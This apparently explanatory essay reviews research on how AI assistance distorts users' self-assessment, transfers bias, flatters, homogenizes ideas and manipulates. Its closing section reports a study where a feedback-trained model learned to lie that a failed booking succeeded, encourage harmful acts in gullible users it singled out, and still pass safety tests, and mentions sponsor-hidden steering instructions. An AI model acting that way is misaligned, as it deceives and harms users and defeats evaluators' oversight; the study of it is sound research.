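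In Study 2, people without AI overestimated their performance just as much as people with it. Those with AI scored 3.6 points higher on average, and their guesses of their own scores were 3.5 points higher, so the model improved performance without correcting the overconfidence that people have on this test anyway. This result doesn't support the headline of Aalto University's news article about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*.

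In Study 1, overestimation was about twice as strong with AI as in the borrowed comparison group, according to the researchers' statistical model, which accounts for guesses being capped at 20. In Study 2, where the comparison group was recruited in the same way and offered the same bonus, overestimation was no stronger with AI than without. The borrowed group probably differed in ways unrelated to AI.

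Before they started Study 1, people predicted that they would get 15.96 problems right with the model, and afterwards they guessed that they had got 16.50 right. Most of the overestimation was there from the start, so the fluency of the model's answers can't have created much of it, though it may have kept people from lowering their estimates when they met difficult problems.

People also guessed that the model alone would have got 17.74 right on average, about four more than it did. The spread of these guesses shows that a few people gave impossible numbers above 20, but the averages were also about 18 in groups with no sign of such answers. People overrated the model by about as much as they overrated their own work with it. Much of what Fernandes and colleagues measured as a failure of metacognition could therefore be miscalibrated trust in the model.

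People also didn't take credit for the model's work. They thought they would have solved 11.61 problems without it, so they believed it had added nearly five points. Judging by the borrowed comparison group, it added about three and a half. They probably also overestimated their unaided ability, but nobody tested them without the model.

People's confidence was only a weak guide to which of their answers were right. In Study 1, it averaged 82 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. Fernandes and colleagues report that 36 of the 246 participants did no better than chance at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. But each person had only about 13 right answers and seven wrong ones. With so few answers, chance alone would produce roughly that many low scores even if everyone were equally good at this.

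The model may have reduced metacognitive efficiency in Study 2, even though the AUCs were nearly identical with and without it. People got 67% of problems right with the model and 49% without it, and better performance normally raises the AUC, so the similar AUCs don't establish that sensitivity was unchanged. Meta-d′ would be difficult to interpret here because it assumes that a person's answer and their confidence draw on the same evidence, and many of these answers came from the model.

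The experiment is also better evidence about delegation than about thinking with a partner. About 59% of participants in Study 1 described relying heavily on the model, typically by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. Another 31 people described it as a collaborator, using phrases like "we did this". They scored 13.1 and guessed 18.2, overestimating by about five points, while those who relied on it heavily overestimated by just under four. Fernandes and colleagues concluded that how people saw the model made little difference, and 31 people is a small group. A larger study of actual collaboration could test whether collaborators do overestimate themselves more.

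The size of the overestimate also depends on the model. GPT-4o got about two-thirds of these problems right. Current models would probably get nearly all of them right, so someone who followed the model's answers and guessed a score of 17 would be guessing too low.

### Do the weakest performers know least?

In 1999, the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people who did badly on a test overestimated themselves the most, while people who did well tended to underestimate themselves. They argued that doing good work and recognizing it take the same skills. Commentators often suggest that AI strengthens this Dunning-Kruger effect by letting people with little knowledge produce expert-looking work.

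Fernandes and colleagues concluded that the Dunning-Kruger effect vanished when people used AI, but a similar pattern remains in the raw scores. In Study 1, the lowest-scoring group averaged 10.8 and guessed 15.3, an overestimate of 4.5 points. Everyone in the highest-scoring group scored 16, and their average guess was 17.7, an overestimate of 1.7 points.

The Dunning-Kruger effect disappeared only in the statistical model. In this model, a person's score depends on their skill, and their guess depends on the same skill plus a bias that the whole group shares, with that sum divided by a noise factor. If the factor is 1, everyone overestimates their skill by the same amount. If it is above 1, everyone's guesses move towards the middle of the scale, so weak performers overestimate most. The estimated factor was 1.78 in the borrowed group without AI and 1.01 with AI. In Study 2 it was 1.53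 without AI and 1.13 with it, though the 1.13 estimate is uncertain enough that a small Dunning-Kruger effect may remain.

Critics argue that the effect is largely a statistical artefact, even when no AI is involved. Suppose every doctor in the invented study would average 78 over many sets of cases, and each guesses a score of 88. On one set, some are unlucky and score 74, while others are lucky and score 82. The unlucky doctors overestimate themselves by 14 points and the lucky ones by 6. The lowest scorers therefore appear to judge themselves worst, even though all the doctors have the same ability and self-knowledge.

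*Skill and self-knowledge* avoided part of this problem by using separate sets of questions to measure skill and errors in self-estimation. The pattern still appeared, but the analysis attributed it overwhelmingly to people's scores, and differences in metacognition contributed almost nothing. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, emphasize that the scale is bounded, so someone who scores near zero has almost no room to underestimate. *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* questions how general the effect is. In defense of the effect, *Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness* cites dozens of replications and argues that chance variation in scores can't explain the results of some experiments.

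An evaluator can mostly leave this dispute to psychologists. In Study 2, people's scores were much closer together when they used the model, because most of them got similar answers from it. Fernandes and colleagues accept that AI may have left people equally skilled and equally unaware of how they were doing, which would not be an improvement in self-knowledge. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that only its weakest doctors misjudge their work when they use a model.

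Knowing about AI did not seem to help. In both studies, people who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly tended to overestimate their scores more. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, went beyond this evidence in telling Aalto University that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". The correlations were about 0.2, so self-rated understanding accounted for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. The questionnaire also asked people to assess their own knowledge, and people who overrate their knowledge may also overrate their test scores. An objective test of AI knowledge would avoid this problem.

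### Metacognitive decoupling

Koch proposes a broader account called AI-mediated metacognitive decoupling. In unaided work, the quality of what someone produces is a decent sign of what they understand. With a model, a novice can produce an expert-looking essay without an expert's understanding. Koch therefore argues that researchers should separately track the output, the person's understanding, their assessment of their own ability, and how closely their confidence matches their performance.

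Decoupling occurs when people's output improves much more than their understanding, their view of themselves rises with their output, and the accuracy of their confidence stays the same or gets worse. Koch expects less decoupling among people who have an independent way to judge their ability, such as expertise or outside feedback.

The law school experiments fit parts of this account. People's guesses rose with their scores, and their calibration didn't improve. But Fernandes and colleagues didn't test people's understanding, and the guesses that rose were about joint performance, which had improved. People's guesses about what they could have done alone barely changed (11.64 before the session and 11.61 after), whereas Koch's account suggests that these should rise. Koch also emphasizes a widening gap between performance and self-assessment when summarizing the experiments, but the control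 group in Study 2 doesn't support this.

The account is also hard to refute as it stands, because it counts both worse and unchanged calibration as decoupling. Its more specific predictions are easier to test. One is that explanations that merely read well will raise people's confidence more than they improve its accuracy, while explanations that show where the person's reasoning differs from the model's will make that confidence more accurate. Koch acknowledges that the evidence comes from a narrow range of tasks and that most of the studies cover only part of the account.

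A full test would grade what people produce with the model, test their understanding without it, and ask them to predict both results. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) comes fairly close. In the study, 85 people, mostly students, tried to learn a concept and solve a logic puzzle, using either a standard chatbot or one of three versions that made them do more of the thinking. After the concept task, those with the standard chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5, but their answers averaged 1.90 out of 3. Those whose chatbot prompted them to explain the idea back rated their understanding at 4.32, and their answers averaged 2.36.

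This looks like decoupling, but the grades on the concept task did not differ reliably between the groups. The clearest difference was on the puzzle, where people whose chatbot gave hints did much better than those with the standard one. We also can't calculate a bias, because the ratings and grades use different scales and nobody knows what grade a rating of 4.65 corresponds to. Asking people to predict their grade would have solved this.

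### When people underestimate themselves

Working with a model can lower people's confidence in themselves as well as inflate it. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), people writing with a language model became less confident in their own ability as the session went on, while their trust in the model rose. The paper suggests this happened because they kept seeing the model produce polished text faster than they could and got little confirmation of their own competence. People whose confidence fell had relied heavily on the model to edit their text, while those who regained confidence had more often asked it to review their writing.

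Learners tend to err in the other direction. *Designing Against Deskilling* cites evidence that people overestimate their understanding when they practise with help they won't have in the test. In one experiment it cites, students who had practised with unrestricted access to a language model later did worse in an exam without it, and didn't recognize that they had.

These results may be consistent. Someone can overrate an essay that the model improved and underrate their own writing. A writer whose confidence falls may be correcting an inflated view or losing a justified one. *Authorship Drift* can't distinguish between these, because it measured writers' belief in their ability but didn't test them unaided. Evaluators should therefore look for both overconfidence and underconfidence. A doctor who underrates her own skill may hand over cases she could have diagnosed, and she then gets less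 practice and fewer chances to discover that she is better than she thinks.

### Whose idea was it?

People can also misjudge how much of the work was theirs, though they do notice, at least immediately afterwards, when a model has done much of the writing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that people who relied heavily on a language model to write an essay reported that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice than unaided writers did, but were about as satisfied with them.

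People have more trouble remembering whether they used AI a week later, especially for ideas. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, asked 184 people to think of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and write a sentence about each solution. People used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About a week later, they saw their sentences again, mixed with sentences they had never seen, and had to say whether they had come up with each idea and written each sentence alone or with AI support.

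| Who supplied the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Remembered who supplied the idea | Remembered who wrote the sentence | Confidence about the idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85.2 |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80.0 |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80.3 |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% | 78.9 |

When people had written up an idea supplied by the chatbot, they identified the idea's source correctly only 37.7% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. They usually remembered the idea as their own rather than merely forgetting where it came from, and their confidence averaged 80 out of 100. Their confidence was less than one point higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so it didn't help identify the mistakes. When people had done everything themselves, the difference was about ten points.

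The high accuracy in the unmixed cases probably overstates how much people remembered. They saw only the sentence during the memory test, and more than half of them said features such as writing style helped them decide. Someone who recognizes their own style and assumes the idea was theirs too will be right when they did everything themselves and wrong when they wrote up the chatbot's idea. Zindulka and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate that people remembered the source of only 39% of the ideas and 62% of the sentences they recognized, and guessed the rest.

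People were worst at remembering where an idea came from when they had written up a model's idea in their own words, which is common in thought partnership. Zindulka and colleagues warn that people who misremember the source may treat the material as more reliable than it is. For example, a doctor who remembers a model's suggestion as her own conclusion has less reason to check it.

The experiment made authorship unusually clear, however, because people working with the chatbot had to copy its text and could only delete parts of it. In a real conversation, a doctor may mention a symptom, the model may connect it with a disease, and the doctor may then rule out two alternatives, so there is no single right answer to whose diagnosis it was. An evaluator can ask the doctor narrower questions a week later, such as who first named the disease and who raised the symptom that decided the case, and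 check her answers against the transcript. The transcript won't include ideas she had before the conversation but never typed, so she should write down possible diagnoses before she opens the chat.

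## Measuring bias: do the person's judgments come to lean the way the model leans?

A doctor who remembers a model's suggestion as her own conclusion may apply it to later patients. If the model's suggestions lean one way, her diagnoses may start to lean the same way, even when she isn't using the model.

Using a model can change the pattern of people's judgments in three ways. The user may pick up the model's own bias. The model may be sycophantic and strengthen the user's existing bias by agreeing with it. Or the model may give many people similar ideas, so that they come to think alike, whether or not the ideas are wrong.

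Each of these changes affects a group's answers differently. When a model's lean passes to its users, their average moves in the model's direction. When a model strengthens what each user already thinks, people who disagreed at the start move further apart, and the average may not move. When everyone picks up the same ideas, the differences between people shrink. An evaluator therefore has to measure the spread of people's answers as well as the average.

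### Lopsided errors

Suppose the researchers in the invented study chose 50 patients with each disease, and in all 20 of its errors the model mistook the rare disease for the common one.

| | Errors toward the common disease | Errors toward the rare disease | All errors | Net lean toward the common disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 20 | 20 | 40 | 0 points |
| Model alone | 20 | 0 | 20 | +20 points |
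| Doctors with the model | 16 | 6 | 22 | +10 points |

The net lean is the difference between the counts of the two kinds of error, as a percentage of all cases. It measures how much someone overuses one answer. With the model, the doctors diagnosed the common disease 60 times, although only 50 patients had it.

With the model, the doctors' accuracy rose, but 73% of their errors (16 of 22) now leaned toward the common disease. They missed the rare disease slightly less often than they had alone (16 times rather than 20), and the errors became lopsided because the model removed most of the mistakes in the other direction. An evaluator should therefore report the number of errors in each direction as well as the total. The total matters because, with 22 errors, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 6 would still occur about 5% of the time if errors were equally likely to go either way.

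The table also can't show that the doctors' own judgment changed. Their 16 errors toward the common disease were in the same 16 cases where they ended up with the model's wrong answer, so overreliance could explain the whole lean. To find out, the hospital could give a withdrawal test of 100 new cases to these doctors and to similar doctors who had used an equally accurate model whose errors were split evenly between the two diseases. The groups would differ only in the lean of their model.

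Suppose the comparison group still makes 20 errors in each direction. The other group's errors might then look like any of these invented results.

| Errors toward the common disease | Errors toward the rare disease | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | The doctors followed the model only while they had it (overreliance) |
| 28 | 12 | They took over its lean (bias transfer) |
| 14 | 14 | They learned something true about telling the diseases apart |
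| 26 | 26 | They lost skill |

Even the second result could reflect something true. The test set has equal numbers of each disease, but suppose 90 of every 100 patients in the doctors' clinic have the common one. Doctors who misdiagnose 40% of each group would make 40 errors per 100 patients. After the shift, they would misdiagnose 24% of patients with the common disease and 56% of those with the rare one, or about 27 patients in total. They would make fewer mistakes overall but miss one or two more cases of the rare disease. Whether that counts as a bias depends on how much worse it is to miss the rare disease, and the hospital has to decide that before it looks at the results.

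### When the model's lean passes to the user

The experiment closest to the invented study is in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023). In its second version, 199 volunteers judged whether tissue samples showed a made-up disease by whether dark or light cells were in the majority. Half of them saw suggestions from a fictitious AI on the first 60 samples. The suggestions were always wrong on one type of sample, which had a 60/40 majority of one colour, and right on the rest. Everyone then judged 25 more samples without help.

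| Error rate on the type of sample the AI got wrong | First phase | Second phase, without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who had the AI in the first phase | 35% | 18% |
| People who never had it | 6% | 5% |

The AI added 29 percentage points of error while people were using it and 13 points after it was removed. A little under half of the effect therefore remained, and the rest looks like overreliance. People made almost no errors on the other types of sample, which rules out a general loss of skill or attention. The second phase also included five new samples that had no right answer because they contained equal numbers of dark and light cells. People who had used the AI classified an average of 2.91 of these in the direction of its errors, compared with 2.15 for people who had not.

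In a third experiment, people's error rate fell only from 37% to 33% when they stopped getting the AI's suggestions. Another group did the task alone first, to test whether practice would protect them, but their error rate still rose from 7% to 37% once they had the AI. About four in five people in this experiment said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's suggestions.

These volunteers had learned the rule only minutes earlier, so some may have decided that the AI understood it better than they did. A doctor with 20 years of experience may be less easily influenced. The second phase also came right after the first, so people may have been slow to start looking carefully again, as Vicente and Matute acknowledge.

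In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied both the source of a model's lean and its effect on people's judgments. Fifty people looked at sets of 12 faces for half a second and said whether each set was, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it classified sets as sad 65% of the time.

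The program amplified the lean because people's answers were inconsistent. A program that can't predict an answer from the faces does best by always giving the more common answer. When the researchers trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "sad", it classified every set as sad.

New participants then did the task with this program as a partner. They answered each question before they saw its answer, so they couldn't copy it. On their own they had said "sad" 49.9% of the time. With the program they said it 56.3% of the time on average, and 61.4% in the last of six blocks. People whose partner was another person showed no reliable change.

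Part of this difference arose because the program answered "sad" more often than the human partners did (65% against 55%). Two more groups were misled about who their partner was, which helps to separate the effect of the answers from the effect of believing they came from an AI.

| Rise in "sad" answers, in percentage points | Told the partner was an AI | Told the partner was a person |
|---|---|---|
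| Answers came from the AI | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| Answers came from people | 2.5 | 0.9 |

People picked up more of the bias when the answers were more lopsided, and still more when they thought a machine had produced them, so both factors seem to matter.

A second task tested whether any inaccurate partner would have the same effect. People estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. One algorithm overestimated by about 25 points. Another made errors of the same average size, but in both directions. People's own estimates became biased only with the first. With a third algorithm, which was always right, their estimates became more accurate. People apparently learn both bias and accuracy from a model, and they are poor at noticing which they are learning. They thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had changed their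 judgments by about the same amount.

Glickman and Sharot also showed people pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of them white men. When people were then asked which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager, they chose the white man 38% of the time, up from 32% before they saw the pictures. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase.

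None of these experiments used a language model. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* comes closer, using character descriptions that GPT-3.5 wrote to reinforce gender stereotypes, challenge them or stay neutral. People's choices of traits for men and women became more or less stereotyped depending on which descriptions they saw. The group that saw descriptions challenging stereotypes is a valuable control because it shows that the direction of the change came from the descriptions. But the study compares choices made before and during use of the AI, so it can't tell whether people's judgments changed lastingly or they only adopted the AI's lean while using it.

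### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Many questions that people discuss with a model have no agreed right answer, so experimenters can't count errors. They can instead give two groups assistants that take opposite sides. If each group moves toward its own assistant's side, the groups can't both be learning the truth.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that suggested text as they typed and was set to argue for one side or the other. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people with an assistant were twice as likely as unaided writers to produce a paragraph that agreed with it, and more likely to say afterwards that they held its opinion.

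The same group followed this with two experiments on 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 with Sterling Williams-Ceci as first author. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In one, people wrote about standardized testing in schools, some with an assistant that favoured it. Those people's opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position, on a five-point scale, than the opinions of people who wrote alone. Another group read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing, and their opinions moved less, so new information can't account for the whole effect.

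About 30% of the people with an assistant never accepted a suggestion, but their opinions still differed from those of the people who wrote alone. This is weaker evidence than the main result because these people chose not to accept suggestions, and someone who already favoured testing might not have needed them.

The other experiment dealt with this problem by recording people's opinions on subjects such as the death penalty and fracking weeks before they wrote. People who wrote with the assistant moved toward its side, while people who wrote alone did not. The researchers also warned some users beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others right afterwards. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American. Most users considered the assistant reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them. Asking people whether a model has swayed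 them is therefore a poor way to measure bias transfer.

Williams-Ceci suggested several explanations to Dolan. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have just written, infer their opinions from it, or find one side's arguments easier to recall. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how the model's suggestions may bias the writing itself. They draw the writer's attention while she is looking for an idea and anchor her thinking to one framing of the subject. She then rewrites the suggestions in her own tone and adds her own experiences, so the model's framing ends up in an argument that sounds like hers. The paper notes that its evidence is not strictly causal.

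In all of these experiments, researchers chose which side the assistant took, so the results are also relevant to manipulation. But a model with an unintended lean could presumably have the same effect. The researchers measured opinions soon after the writing, so how long the change lasts is unknown.

### When the model agrees with the user

In the invented study, the model gives the same diagnosis whatever the doctor thinks, so it can't be sycophantic. It could be if she typed her own guess before asking for its opinion. To test for this, the evaluator can run the model on each case three times: with the guess "common", with the guess "rare" and with no guess. If the diagnosis changes to match the guess, the model is sycophantic.

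The evaluator also has to measure how the model's agreement affects the doctors. Suppose ten doctors are 60% sure that a difficult case is the common disease, and ten are 60% sure it is the rare one. After each has talked to a sycophantic model, all 20 are 80% sure of their first idea. The group's average probability for the common disease is 50% before and after, so a measure of average lean would miss the change. The evaluator can detect it by recording each doctor's confidence before and after the conversation.

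Cheng and colleagues ran the best-known experiments on how sycophancy affects users, with 2,405 participants. They first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

In two of the experiments, people imagined they had written such a post and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-round chat with GPT-4o. The model had hidden instructions to treat their actions either as justified or as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

 

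The table shows how far the approving version moved people's ratings, compared with the disapproving one, on a seven-point scale.

| | How far in the right they felt | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, first experiment | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, second experiment | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

People's letters to the other person in the conflict also differed. Of those who had received disapproving replies, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones. This may be because the approving replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

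The experiments are good evidence that a model's verdict on a conflict affects how people see it. They are weaker evidence that flattery hardens people's views, because Cheng and colleagues had no neutral comparison. The disapproving model may have caused some of the gap by making people doubt themselves. In the live chats, it disapproved no matter what the user had done, and nobody knew who had been at fault, so some of those apologies may have been undeserved. A neutral model would be hard to build, because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. A group that wrote about the conflict without a model would be a simpler comparison, especially if everyone also rated themselves beforehand.

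Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its effect on their judgment. This fits the writing experiments, where warnings also failed. A drop in trust therefore does not prove that people have become harder to influence.

The effect could compound over many conversations. Dohnány et al. argue that a chatbot's tendencies and a user's own biases can reinforce each other, and that in vulnerable people this can strengthen harmful beliefs and deepen isolation. Guingrich and colleagues point to two causes. People look for information that confirms what they think, and a model with a memory of earlier conversations is more likely to produce answers that fit them. This is plausible, but an experiment with one conversation per person can't test it.

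### From an answer to a belief

Guingrich and colleagues use the term "belief offloading" for letting an outside source, such as a model, do the work of forming, keeping or revising a belief. A case counts as belief offloading when the belief comes at least partly from the model, guides what the person does, and lasts. The newcomer at the upmarket supermarket met all three conditions.

In one of their examples, someone asks a model to help word a complaint to a romantic partner, which is ordinary cognitive offloading. But the model also remarks that the partner has been inconsiderate. The user comes to believe that the partner doesn't respect them, starts an argument because of it, and interprets later events the same way. The user's other beliefs about the partner may then change to fit.

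They distinguish this from delegation, in which a person has the model collect the arguments for and against a policy but decides for herself what to believe. The difference is why she holds the belief, which an evaluator could test by later telling her that the model's answer was unreliable, without saying what was wrong with it. She should still be able to defend her view if she weighed the arguments herself, but would have little to support it if she believed it mainly because it was the model's answer.

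Each condition needs its own measurement. To show that the belief depends on the model, researchers have to give similar people different answers at random. To show that people act on it, they have to observe choices as well as survey responses. To show that it lasts, they have to return weeks later and ask about new situations. The experiments on tissue samples, faces, essays and personal conflicts mostly cover the first condition, and none followed people for weeks after they used the AI. Guingrich and colleagues present all three conditions as necessary, but then say that the first two may be enough. Whether the third is required affects the count, because researchers who measure beliefs on the same day will find many more cases than those who wait a month.

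Offloaded beliefs also aren't always harmful. A patient who learns from a model that two of her medicines interact, avoids combining them and remembers this for years could meet all three conditions, and she is better off. The evaluator still has to check whether the belief is true, or at least whether it leans in a way the evidence doesn't support.

### When many people use the same model

If thousands of people ask one model for ideas, each may get a good idea, but the ideas may all be much the same. Researchers usually measure this by calculating how similar people's texts are.

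A program called an encoder turns each text into a long list of numbers, known as an embedding. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two lists is their cosine. Researchers calculate it by multiplying the lists number by number, adding up the results, and dividing by the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A cosine of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means that they have no similarity by this measure. The similarity of a group of texts is the average cosine over all pairs.

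Suppose three of the invented doctors each write an explanation of a case, and an encoder reduces each explanation to two numbers instead of the usual hundreds.

| | First doctor | Second doctor | Third doctor | Cosines of the three pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) | 0.80, 0, 0.60 | 0.47 |
| With the model | (1, 0) | (0.96, 0.28) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96, 0.80, 0.94 | 0.90 |

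Doshi and Hauser (2024) used this kind of measure in an experiment on short stories. Stories by writers who received one story idea from an AI were 0.56 standard deviations more similar to each other than stories by unaided writers.

*Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) shows that text length can easily distort such a measure. Liu had previously reported that conservatives' comments on a Reddit forum became more alike after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, while liberals' comments on another forum changed much less. Liu and Shu then cut each of 20,000 comments to various lengths. With the encoder from the earlier study, the average similarity of the same comments rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150 words, which is eight times the change Liu had reported.

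They also replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length. This removed any real convergence but still reproduced 81% of the difference between conservatives and liberals. On two technical question-and-answer sites, an apparent rise in similarity after ChatGPT's release turned out to reflect longer answers. Their check takes little work, and any study of changes over time should include it. Of the 12 such studies they examined, none that they could verify had adjusted its similarity scores for length.

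Doshi and Hauser's result held up better, probably because they had assigned writers to conditions at random. When Liu and Shu reanalysed the 293 stories with three encoders, the AI-assisted stories were more alike under all three. But the result reversed when they applied a common correction that subtracts the average embedding from every text and then rescales what remains to a standard length. The AI-assisted stories were close to the average, so subtracting it left little more than noise, and rescaling made this noise look like variety.

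Similar wording also doesn't always mean similar ideas. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) found that the programs people submitted to contests on Kaggle, a data science site, had become more alike in their literal text, but found no evidence that people's approaches to the problems had. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examines an earlier claim that language models give much the same answers to open-ended questions. The threshold behind that claim was a similarity score of 0.7, but for about half of the questions, even answers with different ideas typically scored higher.

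A more direct method is to sort the answers by idea and count them. Suppose 20 of the invented doctors each name the most likely cause of a patient's fatigue. Without the model, they name five causes, with four doctors naming each. With it, 16 name one cause and four name another. A common summary is the effective number of ideas, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each idea's share of the answers. Here it falls from 5 to 1 / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 1.47. This count doesn't depend on the answers' length or wording, but somebody has to decide which answers express the same idea.

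People may also converge on one group's habits. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) gave writing tasks to 118 people in India and the United States, some of them with suggestions from a model. The suggestions led Indian participants to adopt Western writing styles. A single similarity score would show that the two groups had become more alike, but not whether one had moved toward the other. To find that out, the evaluator has to compare each group's assisted writing with its unaided writing.

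Convergence can do harm even when everyone's accuracy improves, because people who think alike make the same mistakes. Suppose the hospital in the invented study asks a second doctor about every case, and the doctors' errors are independent except where the model influences them. Without the model, each doctor is wrong on 40 cases, and both are wrong on about 16. With the model, each is wrong on only 22. If those errors were unrelated, both doctors would be wrong on about five cases, but each accepts 80% of the model's 20 wrong answers, so both are wrong on about 13. The model nearly halves each doctor's errors, but the number a second opinion would miss falls only from about 16 to about 13. If the second doctor works without the model, both are wrong on only about nine cases, even though she makes many more mistakes herself.

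## Measuring manipulation: is the person being steered in a way they would reject if they saw it?

A model can lean toward common diseases by accident, or toward a product because somebody profits from it. Suppose the maker of a blood test for the rare disease sponsors the model in the invented study and secretly instructs it to get doctors to order more tests. When a doctor describes a tired patient, the model truthfully tells her that the test catches the disease early, but it doesn't mention that most positive results are false. She thinks it over and orders the test.

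Most people would probably call this manipulation, though it is hard to say exactly why. It isn't coercion, because nobody restricted the doctor's options, and it isn't clearly deception, because the model's output contained nothing false. It doesn't look like rational persuasion either, since she didn't know the model's objective.

### What makes influence manipulative

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten tactics that people commonly call manipulation, including guilt trips, nagging, exaggeration and charm. Philosophers disagree about what these have in common.

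One proposal defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, the way people imagine subliminal advertising works. That definition has to include giving someone a slanted selection of facts. Otherwise it would exclude all ten tactics and the sponsored model, because none of them bypasses reasoning entirely. The doctor did reason about the test, but from facts the model had selected to produce one answer.

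*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) argues instead that manipulation is hidden influence, which people are unaware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The sponsored model fits this definition, but guilt trips and nagging are hard to miss, and people still call them manipulative. The definition also has the odd consequence that the sponsor could stop manipulating doctors just by displaying its instruction on the screen, even if the model kept leaving out the false alarms.

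Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation is sometimes open but always careless. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he later renamed this quality "indifference" because "careless" wrongly suggested that manipulators are lazy. They may plan cleverly, but they choose methods for their effect, not to show the other person good reasons. On this view, the sponsored model is manipulative whether or not doctors know about the sponsor, because it would recommend the test even if the test were useless. The view may be too broad, since it would also count a charity fundraiser as manipulative for picking whichever true facts bring in the most money.

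Each of these last two accounts suggests a check. An evaluator can test for hidden influence by revealing the model's goal to the person, and for indifference by changing the facts. A model that recommends the medical test just as strongly for patients who couldn't benefit from it is not responding to reasons.

### Does a model have to intend it?

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes AI manipulation along four dimensions: the system's incentive to influence people, its intent, how covert the influence is, and the harm. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) adopts a definition of intent that does not depend on whether a model has a mind. Under this definition, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour serves some objective.

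This definition excludes systems that influence people by accident, but it can be hard to apply. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a plan to mislead the user might appear there. But a model might also leave the plan out, or write reasoning that only justifies behavior training had already rewarded.

An evaluator can also look for intent outside the model. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests inferring it from the aims of the designers or the user, the purpose of the product, or foreseeable effects. This is easy for the sponsored model because the sponsor wrote its goal down.

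### Where the steering comes from

A company that builds or deploys a model can give it a goal that users don't see. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) begins with the chatbot Grok, which in May 2025 started inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. That was easy to notice, but the worry is that a company could change a chatbot's instructions more subtly.

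A malicious user can also use a model to manipulate other people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) mentions reports that covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with members of the public. The people who receive the messages are the ones at risk, so studying the user who set up the model would miss the harm.

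Finally, a model can learn to manipulate without anyone wanting it to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small open model from Meta, over several rounds, to earn approval from users simulated by other language models (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024).

In one scenario, the model tried to book a trip and got an error message that the user couldn't see. Users tended to disapprove when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of travelling. In another, people told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and it learned to encourage them.

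Even when only 2% of the therapy users were gullible and rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions. It encouraged them and gave everyone else sensible advice. An evaluator who tested it as a typical user would have found nothing wrong. The manipulative models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Adding safety examples to the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the models' scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better, though it sometimes left subtler manipulation.

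The simulated users were designed to reward this behaviour, so the experiment shows what training can produce if some users give such feedback, but not how many real users do. Cheng and colleagues found that people prefer flattering models, which is one reason to take this possibility seriously.

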